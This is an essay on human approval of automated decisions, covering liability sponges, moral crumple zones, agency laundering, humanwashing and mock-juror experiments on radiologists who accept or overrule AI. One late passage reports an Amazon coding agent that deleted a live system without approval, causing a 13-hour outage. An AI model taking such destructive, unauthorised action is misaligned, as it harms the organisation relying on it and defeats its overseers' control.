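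The argument's main example is the criminal jury, which suits it unusually well. Jurors are ordinary citizens who serve briefly and then return to private life, where the police could arrest them. Judges and officials often have less to fear. A wealthy judge could in principle lose everything and apply for benefits, but she has little reason to expect it. Nearly every human decision-maker passes the test if it requires only that they could legally face the same kind of decision, but many existing judges fail if the risk must be real.

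The caseworker comes closer to satisfying role-reversibility than the judge does. She earns a modest wage and might lose her job, claim benefits, and have a former colleague approve stopping them. That gives her a reason to take the decision seriously, but role-reversibility also requires her to make the judgment herself. If she accepts whatever the model proposes, the model in effect decides the case, and it could never change places with the claimant.

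Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is about judgment in a particular case. The managers who chose the model and set its threshold are also human and could one day claim benefits under the rule they made, much as legislators live under their own laws, but they never considered this claimant. That probably matters more for a criminal conviction, which expresses a community's condemnation of one person, than for a finding that someone earned too much in March, unless the agency also accuses her of fraud.

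### Death by machine decision

The dignity argument has had its greatest influence in the debate over autonomous weapons. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and cannot die. In later work he argued that a weapon that selects its own targets reduces people to objects, represented by ones and zeros. A person targeted by such a weapon cannot hope that someone will see him as a human being and hold fire.

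In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that a killing can be legitimate only if someone has considered whether there is good enough reason for it in the circumstances. That requires understanding what a human life is worth and what its loss means. On his account, a machine can match a target to a description but cannot understand these things, so a death that follows from the match alone is arbitrary, even if the person killed was a lawful target.

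This differs from Sparrow's argument, which was about finding someone to hold responsible. Even if a commander accepted full responsibility for everything an autonomous weapon did, Heyns and Asaro would still object that nobody had decided that the particular person it killed should die.

Critics reply that death by human decision is often no more dignified than death by a machine's decision. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), doubted that autonomous weapons threaten their victims' dignity more than other weapons do. A soldier under shellfire cannot appeal for mercy either, because the gunner is miles away and cannot see him. People who see their victims up close and enjoy what they do commit some of the worst violations of dignity in war.

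Supporters of Heyns and Asaro can answer that the argument concerns how someone reached the decision, not how the victim experiences it. The gunner's commander did at least decide to attack that position at that time, but he did not consider each man in it. If dignity requires someone to consider each death, much ordinary warfare violates it, and autonomous weapons are not a special case. If a decision about the attack as a whole is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area for ten minutes may have made one. Supporters need a standard that permits artillery but excludes the autonomous weapon, and it is difficult to find one that is not a matter of degree.

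Asaro's argument requires deliberation, so a signature would not satisfy it. If an officer approves a list of targets as fast as the system produces them, the deaths are as arbitrary as if no one had approved them. Much of the argument's force also comes from the fact that killing is irreversible. An agency that wrongly denies a claimant money can repay her later, though it cannot give back the flat she lost in the meantime.

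### Hearing, individual attention and reasons

Under the weak claim, the approver must hear the affected person, consider what is particular to that person's case, give the real reasons for the decision, and be open to challenge. She also needs the power to change the result, because otherwise the hearing cannot affect it.

One possible safeguard named in Article 15 of the directive was an arrangement that let a person put her point of view. Bygrave argues that those formally responsible must receive this view and take it into account before they make a final decision. He also points out that people had a right to know the logic of such decisions, so the organisation had to understand that logic and keep a record of it. An approver likewise needs to understand a proposal to explain it reliably.

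The caseworker meets almost none of these requirements. The claimant does not know that the agency is considering stopping her payments, her latest letter is not in the file, and the caseworker cannot explain why the model selected her. The two also never meet, but this is the least serious problem. The agency could warn claimants two weeks before stopping their payments, show their replies on the caseworker's screen, and print a name and telephone number on the decision.

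These changes would take time. Speaking to all 400 claimants for 15 minutes each would take 100 hours a day, and the four caseworkers have 28 hours between them. If 60 claimants responded to the warning by asking for a call, those calls would take 15 hours, leaving 13 hours for the other 340 files, or about 2.3 minutes each.

Under the weak claim, this might be a good exchange, because it moves human attention to the people who want it. It also suggests that requiring approval of every case is not the natural way to meet the claim. Article 22 already leaves it to some people to ask for human intervention, and Jeremias Adams-Prassl and colleagues, writing about workplaces, would place people before, after and above the automated decision as well as in it. The danger is that some people will never ask, like the claimants in Michigan who missed the agency's online questionnaires.

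The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that these considerations justify a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examined four possible grounds for one: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand that the state reason about individuals, and harmful side effects of machine decisions. He concluded that none justifies a general right, and instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court.

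His objection is most damaging to the weak claim, because that claim values the human for functions that something else might perform. Software can accept a claimant's letter and can sometimes state which fact would have changed the result. Human officials often give reasons they thought of after deciding.

But statistical calibration is a property of groups. If the agency's model gives each of the 400 claimants a 95% chance of being ineligible, and 380 of them are, the model is perfectly calibrated. The other 20 still lose their money, and it doesn't help them that the predicted number of errors was correct. A hearing gives each claimant a chance to show that she is eligible.

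That benefit still comes from correcting errors, and Huq could reply that a better model would also shrink that group of twenty. The remaining 380 claimants are a harder test for the weak claim. A hearing cannot save their payments. It can only give them an honest reason and a chance to speak to someone who could have decided otherwise. Experiments could help measure how much people value this. A defender of the weak claim would add that the agency owes these claimants a hearing even if few of them take it up.

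## The case that approval steps shift blame and lend false legitimacy

Most critics of approval steps agree that someone should answer for a decision and that the affected person deserves respect, but they doubt that a signature achieves either. They argue first that the approver takes the liability and blame, though she often had the least control over the outcome. Second, they argue that her involvement leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, an agency might pay every claim itself and never blame a caseworker, yet still cite her signature when a journalist asks whether its model works.

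### Liability sponges and moral crumple zones

The argument that approval steps shift blame began with aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, studied how American courts and regulators had treated the autopilot. Responsibility stayed with pilots and airlines, rather than moving to designers, as software took over more of the flying. Federal rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, whether she uses the autopilot, misuses it or leaves it off. In one case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not switching the autopilot on. In another, the plaintiff argued that an airliner hit a mountain because its crew had unknowingly turned the autopilot off with an unguarded switch. The manufacturer won because its manual warned about the switch.

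Elish and Hwang call the operator a "liability sponge" who absorbs the liability for actions shared by many people and machines. In aviation, the airline often pays, so injured passengers can still be compensated. But Elish and Hwang object that the people who designed the software and cockpit displays are rarely held responsible. A manufacturer can lose in court if physical evidence of a defect survives, but a crash usually destroys it.

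Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, extended the idea from liability to blame. A car's crumple zone collapses to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish says she is describing public perceptions of responsibility, mainly in the United States, and not legal doctrine.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but wrote that the accident would have been minor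 "except for human failures".

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a recoverable stall. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish adds that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. American guidance sets the takeover time at three seconds in cruise and one second on approach.

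People do not always blame the operator. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The first public reports came nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones form most easily just after a highly publicised accident, when few facts are available. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are.

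These operators were running machines, not approving proposed decisions. The closest parallel to an approval step is a feature Tesla planned in 2015, in which the driver would press the turn signal to accept a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, that the car had planned. In *When your self-driving car crashes*, published in Quartz, Elish and Hwang warned that designers have an incentive to give a driver just enough control for a court to blame her. They did not show that any designer had acted on this incentive, but it exists wherever the law ties liability to the last person who could have intervened.

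### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to guidance from England's National Health Service. Under this guidance, a healthcare professional must make the final decision when AI supports it, and may be legally accountable for the result. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's statement of interests.

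Their example is a tool that reads a diabetic patient's electronic records and recommends starting insulin. The clinician can talk to the patient and reject the advice, so she has formal control. But she may know nothing about the tool's training data, and so may not realise that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Its recommendation may also make her doubt her own correct assessment. She takes on liability that would otherwise fall on those who designed, bought and installed the tool, although she had no say in how it reaches its recommendations.

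An injured patient will usually find it easier to sue the clinician than the developer. Lawton and colleagues add that British product liability law increases this difference. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Where it does apply, courts judge the product as it was when supplied, which leaves out later updates and anything the system has since learned. A clinician who loses can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but she must prove the developer's liability, and the contract may exclude such claims.

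Even if the hospital pays the damages, the clinician has still been found negligent. However, the paper uses existing doctrine to predict what courts would do, and it reports no case in which a clinician lost after following an AI recommendation.

### The collision of the USS *John S. McCain*

Critics of automation often cite a naval accident in which sailors, but not the equipment's makers, faced charges. In the early hours of 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the events on the bridge for the news organisation ProPublica.

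The ship had a new touch-screen navigation system, which the Navy had bought partly to reduce the number of sailors needed to steer a destroyer. It had raised more than 60 alarms that August, mostly false ones about the steering. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted it and put it in backup manual mode. In normal mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm before steering passed from one to the other. Backup mode removed that safeguard. The danger was not clear to Sanchez, and the Navy itself had not fully understood it.

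Sanchez then told the helmsman, who had steered the ship only six times before, to keep the wheel while a second sailor took over the speed control. During the transfer, someone accidentally moved the steering to the second sailor's station too. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. A small box of green text on each screen showed which station had control, but neither man noticed it. The controls for the two propellers were also no longer linked, so when the second sailor slowed the ship, only the left propeller slowed and the ship swung left. It hit the tanker three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report.

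The Navy charged Sanchez with negligent homicide, hazarding a vessel and dereliction of duty. According to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*, prosecutors withdrew the first two charges in return for a guilty plea to the third. The U.S. Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018) records a sentence of a reprimand and the loss of $2,000 a month in pay for three months. CBS News' *Former USS John McCain officer pleads guilty after deadly collision* reported that he also had to ask to retire. A chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction in a separate court-martial, according to the Associated Press (2018). His job had been to train sailors on the system, and he had received less than an hour of instruction on it himself.

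In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named the Navy's poor oversight of the ship as the main cause, because it had led to inadequate training and procedures. The NTSB found no malfunction in the steering, but concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the sailors' errors more likely. When Miller and colleagues published their investigation, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The Navy had chosen the system's maker, Northrop Grumman, to install an improved version with physical throttles.

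Sanchez is an imperfect example of a crumple zone. He chose backup mode, and he rejected advice from his navigator and his second in command to put more crew on watch because he wanted the crew to sleep another hour. The Navy also disciplined several admirals, though it spared its most senior leaders. The chief petty officer is a better example, since he was held responsible for training that nobody had equipped him to give. Nobody on the bridge was approving a machine's proposal, so the case supports only part of the argument against approval steps. It shows that an institution can punish the people who used a confusing interface but not those who designed and bought it, even when investigators have identified the interface as part of the problem.

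### What it costs to answer for a system one cannot change

An approver can suffer even if nobody sues her. Clinicians involved in accidents often feel responsible even when the fault lies with the organisation, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress, or kill themselves. Researchers call them "second victims". Lawton and colleagues note that many recover partly by learning what went wrong and changing their practice. A clinician who cannot find out why a tool gave bad advice loses that way of coping, and may learn only to distrust the tool.

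Approvers also face pressure before anything goes wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026, in the medical journal *The BMJ*) describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool was right.

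Her legal fear may be exaggerated, at least in the United States. Price and colleagues conclude that a physician who follows standard care is not liable for rejecting AI advice that departs from it. But the approval step requires extra paperwork only when she disagrees with the tool, so it will encourage her to agree regardless of her legal risk.

The American and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly argue that required review of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a prompt at each step, often works as a "liability shield" for the organisation. They also argue that most of these reviews are a box-ticking exercise, though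 they give no figures.

Medsker and Virmani also describe a harm that the crumple zone concept doesn't cover. People who correct a system's mistakes every day make it look reliable, and the system gets the credit. A caseworker who repeatedly reports the same fault but can't fix it may come to feel complicit in it. They compare this to moral injury, a term from trauma research for the harm of having to witness or take part in wrongs one cannot prevent.

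### How a nominal approver makes a weak system acceptable

The charge of false legitimacy concerns the decision to adopt a system. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies, argues that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the policies therefore offer false security. A legislature worried about an algorithm's errors requires a human to check its output, considers the problem solved and permits the algorithm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the charge that the policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency can blame the reviewer.

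The invented benefits agency could mislead people by leaving out a single figure. It can truthfully announce that a trained caseworker approves every payment stop, even though she misses 16 of the 20 wrong stops each day. People who don't know this will probably assume she catches many more.

Green's argument depends on how badly people perform as overseers. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses concentrated in decision tasks. That comparison is demanding, because a reviewer can catch some of a model's errors even when the pair does worse than a very good human working alone. The analysis therefore undermines extravagant claims for human review more than modest ones.

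The argument also relies on the assumption that agencies would hesitate to adopt a weak algorithm if they had no approver to point to. Michigan's agency did not hesitate to use a computer system to accuse claimants of fraud without anyone approving the accusations. An approval requirement may sometimes have made a bad system politically acceptable, but agencies are not always cautious without one.

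*Strange Loops* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, distinguishes whether a human has authority over a decision from whether she appears to have it. It calls the appearance of authority without the reality "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for a feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. The false appearance is itself a problem because it misleads individuals about the system they are dealing with and makes it harder for the public to decide how much automation it wants. For example, a claimant who believes that a caseworker weighed her file may write a letter explaining her circumstances, when she would do better to ask how often the model is wrong.

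Wilson and colleagues call the language that creates this impression "humanwashing", by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting products. They trace the "loop" in "human in the loop" to robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and a person could literally stand within the circuit. A decision about a loan or a benefit has no such return path, so the phrase doesn't specify what the person does. They advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. They conclude that the phrase is probably humanwashing if the human has no evident effect.

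This test is useful for challenging claims that a human makes a system safer, but it would be too harsh if applied to every approval step. An organisation is human-washing only if the person's actual role differs from what the organisation implies. If an official gives a claimant a real hearing and then stops her payments anyway, the official hasn't changed the outcome, but the agency hasn't deceived anyone if it promised only a hearing.

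Some laws give organisations a reason to create that gap, among them the European rules on solely automated decisions and the American exemption for tools that a clinician can review. Lawton and colleagues note that developers can bring a tool to market faster and more cheaply by presenting it as support for a clinician.

### Agency laundering

A manager can also use an approver to hide her own part in a decision. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) illustrates this with a university department. The chair wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to, but fears her colleagues' anger. She appoints a committee of people who she knows will abolish it, presents them as neutral, and tells anyone who complains that the committee decided.

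On their definition, someone launders her agency when five conditions hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She ensures that a process, person or entity plays a causal part in it.
3. She presents that intermediary as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures the extent of her own causal part.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for what she is responsible for.

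The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the chair had appointed the same committee because she believed in democratic decisions, she would owe her colleagues only her reasons for delegating. In the original case, she owes them her reasons for abolishing the subject, and the committee lets her avoid giving them.

Rubel and colleagues mostly discuss people who use software to avoid blame. In 2017, reporters found that Facebook's advertising system let buyers target users in anti-Semitic categories, which algorithms had compiled from users' profiles. The company replied that it had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues argue that the reply directed attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to run it with minimal supervision, which saved the cost of having people approve the categories.

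The intermediary in their definition can be a person, so an approver can serve the same purpose. Suppose the director of the benefits agency chose the model, set its threshold and fixed the caseload at 100 files a day. When claimants protest, she says that experienced caseworkers make every decision. That is formally true, but 396 of the 400 daily proposals take effect unchanged. The claimants want to know why she chose that threshold and that pace, and she refers them to caseworkers who chose neither.

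### Whether better approvers would answer the critics

Defenders of approval can accept most of these examples and blame the institutions for how they treated the people involved. The Air France pilots lacked practice, the *McCain*'s crew lacked training, and the diabetes clinician lacks information about her tool. None of them meets the conditions for fair responsibility set out earlier, and their institutions could have done better. Lawton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose a tool that predicts blood test results or the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, then leaves the clinician and patient to discuss the choice. The clinician would still make the final decision, and they think she should be more comfortable accepting liability for it because she would understand the decision and have a real choice.

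Defenders also warn that removing the approver may leave nobody accountable. In Britain, an injured patient with no clinician to sue might have to rely on a product liability statute that does not seem to cover the software, or prove that the hospital was negligent as an organisation. Elish and Hwang similarly warn that making software a legal person could let its designers escape responsibility.

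Two cases that Medsker and Virmani describe suggest that the approver matters less than either side assumes, since a company can be held responsible, or an employee blamed, even when nobody approved what the AI did. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. No employee had approved the advice, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the company responsible. This was an easy case because the claim was small and the cause obvious. In December 2025, by their account, an Amazon coding agent deleted a live system without approval, causing a 13-hour outage, and the company attributed it to "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad.

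Better working conditions would answer the charge about blame, but they are not possible in every job. Lawton and colleagues report that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, and no amount of training prepares a driver for that. In other jobs better conditions are possible, but employers save money by hurrying approvers. Vicarious liability gives employers some reason to pay for better review, but developers have no such reason if claimants rarely sue them. The charge therefore holds against laws that require an approver and make her answerable without requiring anyone to equip her for the task.

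Capable approvers would also weaken Green's argument, because his first premise is that people cannot do the job. But even capable approvers would help least with faults in the rule. A better-rested investigator in Michigan would still have averaged claimants' wages, because that was the agency's practice. An approver can reject a case but usually cannot withdraw the model or change the rule. Her approval is poor evidence that the agency should be using that model or rule, which is why Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it.

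The defenders' reply does little to answer the charge of agency laundering. Even if the department chair's committee consisted of diligent experts with all the time they needed, she would still be hiding behind them, because the wrong lies in what she conceals. The benefits director could stop laundering without hiring anyone if she published the model's error rate and explained why she chose the threshold and the caseload. Sixteen claimants a day would still lose their money by mistake, but they would know whom to ask about it.

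## Who is blamed when an approved decision goes wrong

Defenders of human approval want a named person to be responsible for a harmful decision, and critics fear that this person will be blamed for other people's mistakes. Courts have decided too few negligence cases about medical AI to show how they usually treat the person who approved the decision. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge a physician in a fictional lawsuit.

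### Mock jurors and a missed diagnosis

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues published one such experiment, with 1,334 American adults, in the journal *NEJM AI*. In one group, 652 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other 682 read about one who missed cancer in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. Each participant then answered yes or no to a single question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient or the family.

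The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI. In the others, an AI tool either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned the tool's error rate. If the tool had missed the abnormality, they learned that its false omission rate was 1%, meaning that one in a hundred scans it calls clear contains the abnormality. If it had found the abnormality, they learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half the scans it flags are normal. The table gives the share who sided against the radiologist, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

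| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate stated | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate stated | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The second row is the closest to an approved decision that goes wrong, because the tool reported nothing and the radiologist agreed. Participants blamed her about as often as they blamed a radiologist who had worked alone, and the small differences were not statistically significant. This is roughly what defenders of approval hope for, since the tool's error did not excuse her. But participants could find only for or against the radiologist, and nobody asked them about the hospital or the developer.

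Overruling the tool was much riskier for the radiologist than agreeing with it. In the brain-bleed story, 72.9% of participants sided against her when she had dismissed a correct warning, almost 23 percentage points more than when she had agreed with a tool that was wrong. The patient's injury was the same in both versions.

Stating the error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed story. In the cancer story, the reductions were only 7.1 and 5.6 points, and with about 136 people reading each version, chance could easily produce differences of that size. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it makes mistakes.

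Participants may also have reasoned well. If a tool that rarely misses a bleed missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see. If half of a tool's warnings are false, a radiologist has less reason to change her mind when it gives one. Bernstein's explanation implies that a lawyer could help almost any radiologist by reminding jurors that AI is fallible, but if participants reasoned this way, the help depends on the tool's error rates. Either way, the radiologist needs to know those rates, which her hospital may never have obtained from the developer.

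When participants learned of the 1% rate, only about a third sided with a patient whose brain bleed both the tool and the radiologist had missed. Disclosing the rate can therefore protect the radiologist, but the patient would have to seek compensation elsewhere and might get none.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI result

Bernstein and colleagues next tested whether how the radiologist works affects how much people blame her. They published the experiment as a 2025 preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, and in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician needed a brain scan to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a blood-thinning drug that can worsen bleeding. An AI tool correctly flagged the scan as abnormal,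 but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, she read it first without AI and again after seeing the warning, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people given the first version, 106 (74.7%) found that she had breached her duty, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) given the second.

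In the second version, the radiologist reads the scan an extra time and forms an opinion before the AI can influence it. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes, so it does not show whether a radiologist who read the scan twice with the warning visible would gain the same protection. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

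Carey points out in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the 52.9% who sided against the radiologist after double reading is close to the 56.3% who sided against a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. Double reading therefore seems to remove the extra blame for overruling AI, but most of the blame for missing the bleed remains.

In an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice must weigh the extra time a second reading takes against the lower legal risk. Patients might benefit too, since his group has found that a wrong AI result can lead radiologists into errors they did not make without it. The invented benefits agency would need eight caseworkers instead of four if they had to judge each file both before and after seeing the model's proposal, at 4.2 minutes a reading.

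Carey describes an arrangement at Virtual Radiologic, an American company that runs its AI tool only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the tool's result differs from the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and can return it to the first, who decides whether to change the report. This keeps the first opinion independent of the tool and takes extra time only when the two differ. But a physician treating a stroke may already have acted on the signed report.

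### Accepting or rejecting an unusual dose

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told American adults about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating suggests less liability. The researchers analyzed responses from 1,356 people after excluding about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

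In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table shows the average ratings from both studies.

| AI recommended | Physician | Dose given | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
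| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

Under the negligence rule that Price and colleagues described, a physician who gives the standard dose is not liable, whatever the AI recommended. The participants in 2020 instead thought it slightly more reasonable to accept a nonstandard dose from the AI than to reject it and give the standard one. By 2023, neither Americans nor Germans made a significant distinction between the two.

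Both studies found a penalty for rejecting standard advice, but among Americans it shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed in the three years between the studies, or differences in wording and recruitment may explain the drop. Tacconelli and colleagues also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts where American courts use juries. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they rated a colleague 0.72 points lower for rejecting standard advice.

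These results are less discouraging for the corrective role than those of the radiology experiments. A physician who rejects strange AI advice in favour of standard care seems to attract little or no extra blame. The physician who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care received the lowest ratings, and she would have had to justify departing from standard care even before AI existed.

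In both sets of experiments, the physician overruled an AI that turned out to be right. That reflects how lawsuits arise, because a physician who overrules bad advice usually prevents an injury, which leaves nothing to sue over. Jurors therefore see a biased sample of overrides, and they already know the outcome. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. An AI warning may leave a permanent record that the abnormality was pointed out, since some institutions store the tool's findings with the images.

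### How people divide blame between the approver and others

A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two experiments in which participants could also blame other people. In both, an AI triage tool wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

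In the first experiment, which had 260 participants, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the tool was running. Participants rated her very differently when she had no control, but much the same in the other two roles. The difference between approval and monitoring, which matters to Baum and Laux, apparently matters little to the public when someone dies. A hospital that replaced approval with monitoring would probably not spare its nurses much blame.

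The second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible. This supports only part of the crumple-zone argument, because although the system's bad design did not reduce the nurse's blame, the people who gave it to her were blamed too.

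Surveys also find that people blame several parties at once, though these findings don't establish who would pay. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a 2026 survey in Romania, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises earlier surveys in which the public mostly blamed physicians, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

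In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted an identifiable physician to remain responsible. The physicians accepted this but complained that they do not control how the tools work. One physician wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought they were unlikely to do so.

### Why a cautious approver may defer

If juries punish physicians for overruling AI, physicians who fear lawsuits have a reason to agree with it. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists, because a plaintiff will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. Patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests that everyone pays for.

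A simple calculation gives an idea of how strong this incentive is. Suppose a radiologist doubts an AI warning and cares only about her own liability. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is right. Let *r* be the probability that a jury holds her liable if she overrules a correct warning, and *a* the probability that it holds her liable if she accepts a false one. Overruling exposes her to a risk of *q* × *r*, and accepting to a risk of (1 − *q*) × *a*. Overruling is the safer choice for her only if

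*q* < *a* / (*a* + *r*).

The brain-bleed experiment suggests that *r* is 72.9%. These experiments did not measure *a*, but it is probably low, because a needless scan rarely leads to a large claim. If *a* is 10%, she should overrule the warning only when she thinks the warning is less than 12% likely to be right.

But most of that pressure comes from the difference between missing a brain bleed and ordering an unnecessary scan, rather than from AI. That difference would make a conscientious physician cautious even if nobody could sue her. If jurors blamed her only as often as they blamed a radiologist working alone, 56.3% of the time, the threshold would be 15%. Whatever value *a* takes, the extra blame for contradicting AI lowers the threshold by at most 6.5 percentage points.

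The calculation treats the share of individual participants as the probability of a verdict, and a real jury's deliberations could widen the gap. It also assumes that the radiologist is calm and knows the odds. *Radiologist burnout* reports that in a survey of breast-imaging specialists, fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of them. Radiologists with this fear may defer more than the odds justify.

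A hospital's own rules can also give clinicians a reason to agree with the AI. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* sets out the rules of a hospital in Shenzhen, where a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability. A clinician who is unsure therefore does better to agree, because she may then share the liability for any harm. The rules do hold developers liable for proven design flaws and for known errors that they failed to correct, and the hospital liable for training and maintenance.

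The accountability role can undermine the corrective role in this way. If the caseworkers in the invented agency became too anxious to reject anything, they would correct no errors, but the agency would still have a signature on every stop. The pressure on them would more likely come from a manager asking why they reject so many proposals than from a jury.

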